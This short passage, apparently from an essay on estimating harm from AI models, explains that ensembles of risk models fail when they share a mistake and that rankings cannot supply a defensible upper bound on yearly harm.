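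This works only if the models don't share a mistake. If all of them overestimate how quickly hospitals install updates, they will all rank patching too high. Some decisions also require an estimate of the amount of harm. A company choosing where to spend its next million dollars can use a ranking, but one that wants to show that its AI model adds less than $1 billion of harm a year needs an upper limit it can defend, which current methods can't supply.
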